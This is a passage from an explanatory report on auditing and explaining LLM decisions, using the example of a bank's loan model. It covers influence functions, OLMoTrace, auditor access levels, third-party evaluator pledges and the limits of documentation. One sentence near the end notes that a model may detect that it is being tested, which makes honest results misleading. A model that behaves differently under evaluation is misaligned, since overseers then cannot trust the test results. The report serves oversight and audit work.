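influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

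Here θ stands for the model's parameters and f for the quantity to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability of "decline". L(z, θ) is the model's error in predicting the document z. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and H is a matrix describing how the gradient of the total training error changes with the parameters. The formula estimates how the parameters would shift if z counted slightly more in training, and then how that shift would change f. A positive result means the document made "decline" more likely.

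Suppose a model has only one parameter. Raising it increases f at a rate of 2 and reduces the error on z at a rate of 3, and H is 4. The influence of z on f is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. If z is one of a million equally weighted documents, removing it would lower f by only about 0.0000015. A single document rarely has much effect, so researchers mostly use influence functions to rank documents and look for patterns among the highest-ranked ones.

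For a model with 70 billion parameters, H would have about 4.9 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used several approximations in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) to reach models of up to 52 billion parameters:

- They treated the layers as independent and described each layer's part of H with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this replaces 10¹⁶ numbers with roughly 2 × 10⁸.
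- They added a constant to H so that small errors would not have a huge effect on its inverse.
- They could shortlist documents that shared words with the prompt and answer, because calculating ∇L for every training document costs about as much as training the model again.

Researchers who estimated how training documents influence a model's output found that the most influential documents for small models often just shared words with the prompt, while those for larger models were more often related in meaning. Shortlisting documents by shared words can therefore leave out the kind that matters most in a large model. Their method also estimates the effect of slightly changing the finished model, which may differ from the effect of retraining it without the document.

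*OLMoTrace* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids these calculations by matching text. The Allen Institute for AI built it for its own OLMo models, whose training data it publishes. The software works in four steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches with the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each stretch.
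4. Rank the documents by how closely they resemble the prompt and answer.

The search covers trillions of tokens and takes seconds. But a match shows only that the words were in the training data, and the search tool's developers warn against treating the matched text as the cause of the answer. The phrase "exceeds our maximum debt-to-income ratio" might appear in thousands of letters that had no influence on this refusal. Matching would also miss a document that expresses the same idea in different words.

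Outsiders can't use either method when the training data are secret. Influence functions require both the data and the parameters, so a bank that downloads an open model usually can't trace the model's answers to training examples. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. There are exceptions besides OLMo. For example, a Swiss public consortium released its model's parameters, data and training code.

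The EU's public summary describes sources rather than individual documents, so it doesn't solve this problem. A provider could instead run the search itself and show an auditor the matching passages without handing over the whole dataset. The auditor would have to trust that the search covered everything, or check it with passages already known to be in the data.

### What each kind of access permits

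Most outsiders have very limited access to models. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that developers most often released their notable 2025 models through an interface and that few shared their training code.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than this. They distinguish access to the model's inputs and outputs from access to its internals, and add what they call outside-the-box access, meaning the developer's data, code, documentation and internal test results. Applied to the loan model, the differences look like this:

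| What the auditor can use | What the auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| An interface for prompts and replies | Change the postcode in a file, rerun it and compare the decisions | Finding rare failures efficiently, or seeing how the network processed the file |
| The parameters | Calculate gradients, study features and circuits, and train the model further to see what it will do | Tracing an answer to its training documents |
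| The parameters and training data | Calculate influence scores, search for matching text and check whether test questions were in the data | Learning why the developer made its choices |
| The developer's records and staff | Compare published results with internal ones and ask about tests that went badly | Anything the developer never recorded or tested |

The strongest argument for giving auditors the parameters is that it helps them find rare failures. If a model makes a serious mistake on one file in 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 random files has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. With the parameters, the auditor can compute gradients and use them to search for changes that push the model towards the mistake. For common problems, such as a general bias against certain postcodes, access through an interface is often enough.

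Developers object to giving auditors more than prompt access because auditors could leak the parameters or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors don't need their own copy of the model. They could work on the developer's premises, or send their analyses through a secure interface that returns only the results, under a contract with penalties for leaks. The risk of leaks is therefore a poor reason to limit auditors to prompts, though it does justify controlling how they get access.

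Some companies promised outsiders wider access in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

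The value of such promises depends on the terms. An evaluator has reasons to be lenient if the developer selects and pays them and they need its permission to publish. The terms also affect whether evaluators can choose their own tests, see the company's unpublished results, and stay long enough to examine updates. Wan and colleagues found that only five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, so readers often can't check for a conflict of interest.

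An evaluator at the model's developer also won't examine the bank's prompt, lending policy or output filter. The bank would have to give an auditor access to its own system and a sample of past files and decisions. It can do this without the developer's help, and can include the model's parameters if it runs an open model.

### What the bank still has to trust

Documentation does best on three of the seven principles. Article 53 and the Model Documentation Form match information to particular recipients, which satisfies much of the audience principle. Documentation also has a clear scope if it names the model version and states that its results are averages. It is the natural place to state limits, but only four of the 13 companies in the index evaluated their models' risks before release and published the results at launch.

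Documentation can't faithfully explain a refusal, since it makes no claim about any single output. Its intelligibility depends on the reader, and a system card written for safety researchers may be of little use to a loan officer. A bank could test this on its own loan officers. Documentation could also record how the LLM compared with a simple scorecard, but Article 53 of the EU AI Act doesn't require that comparison.

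The bank mostly has to take the contents on trust. Only two of the 13 companies published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the companies' tests of what their models can do. A developer can report the tests that went well and omit others. Even honest results may be misleading if the model detected the test, which is the problem Rost raised.

The documentation may also describe a different model from the one the bank uses. Providers sometimes serve a compressed version that needs less computing, and its error rates may differ from the published ones. Six of the 13 companies, including Amazon and Meta, have not published a protocol for numbering and retiring versions. The bank can check for unannounced changes by rerunning its test files every week.
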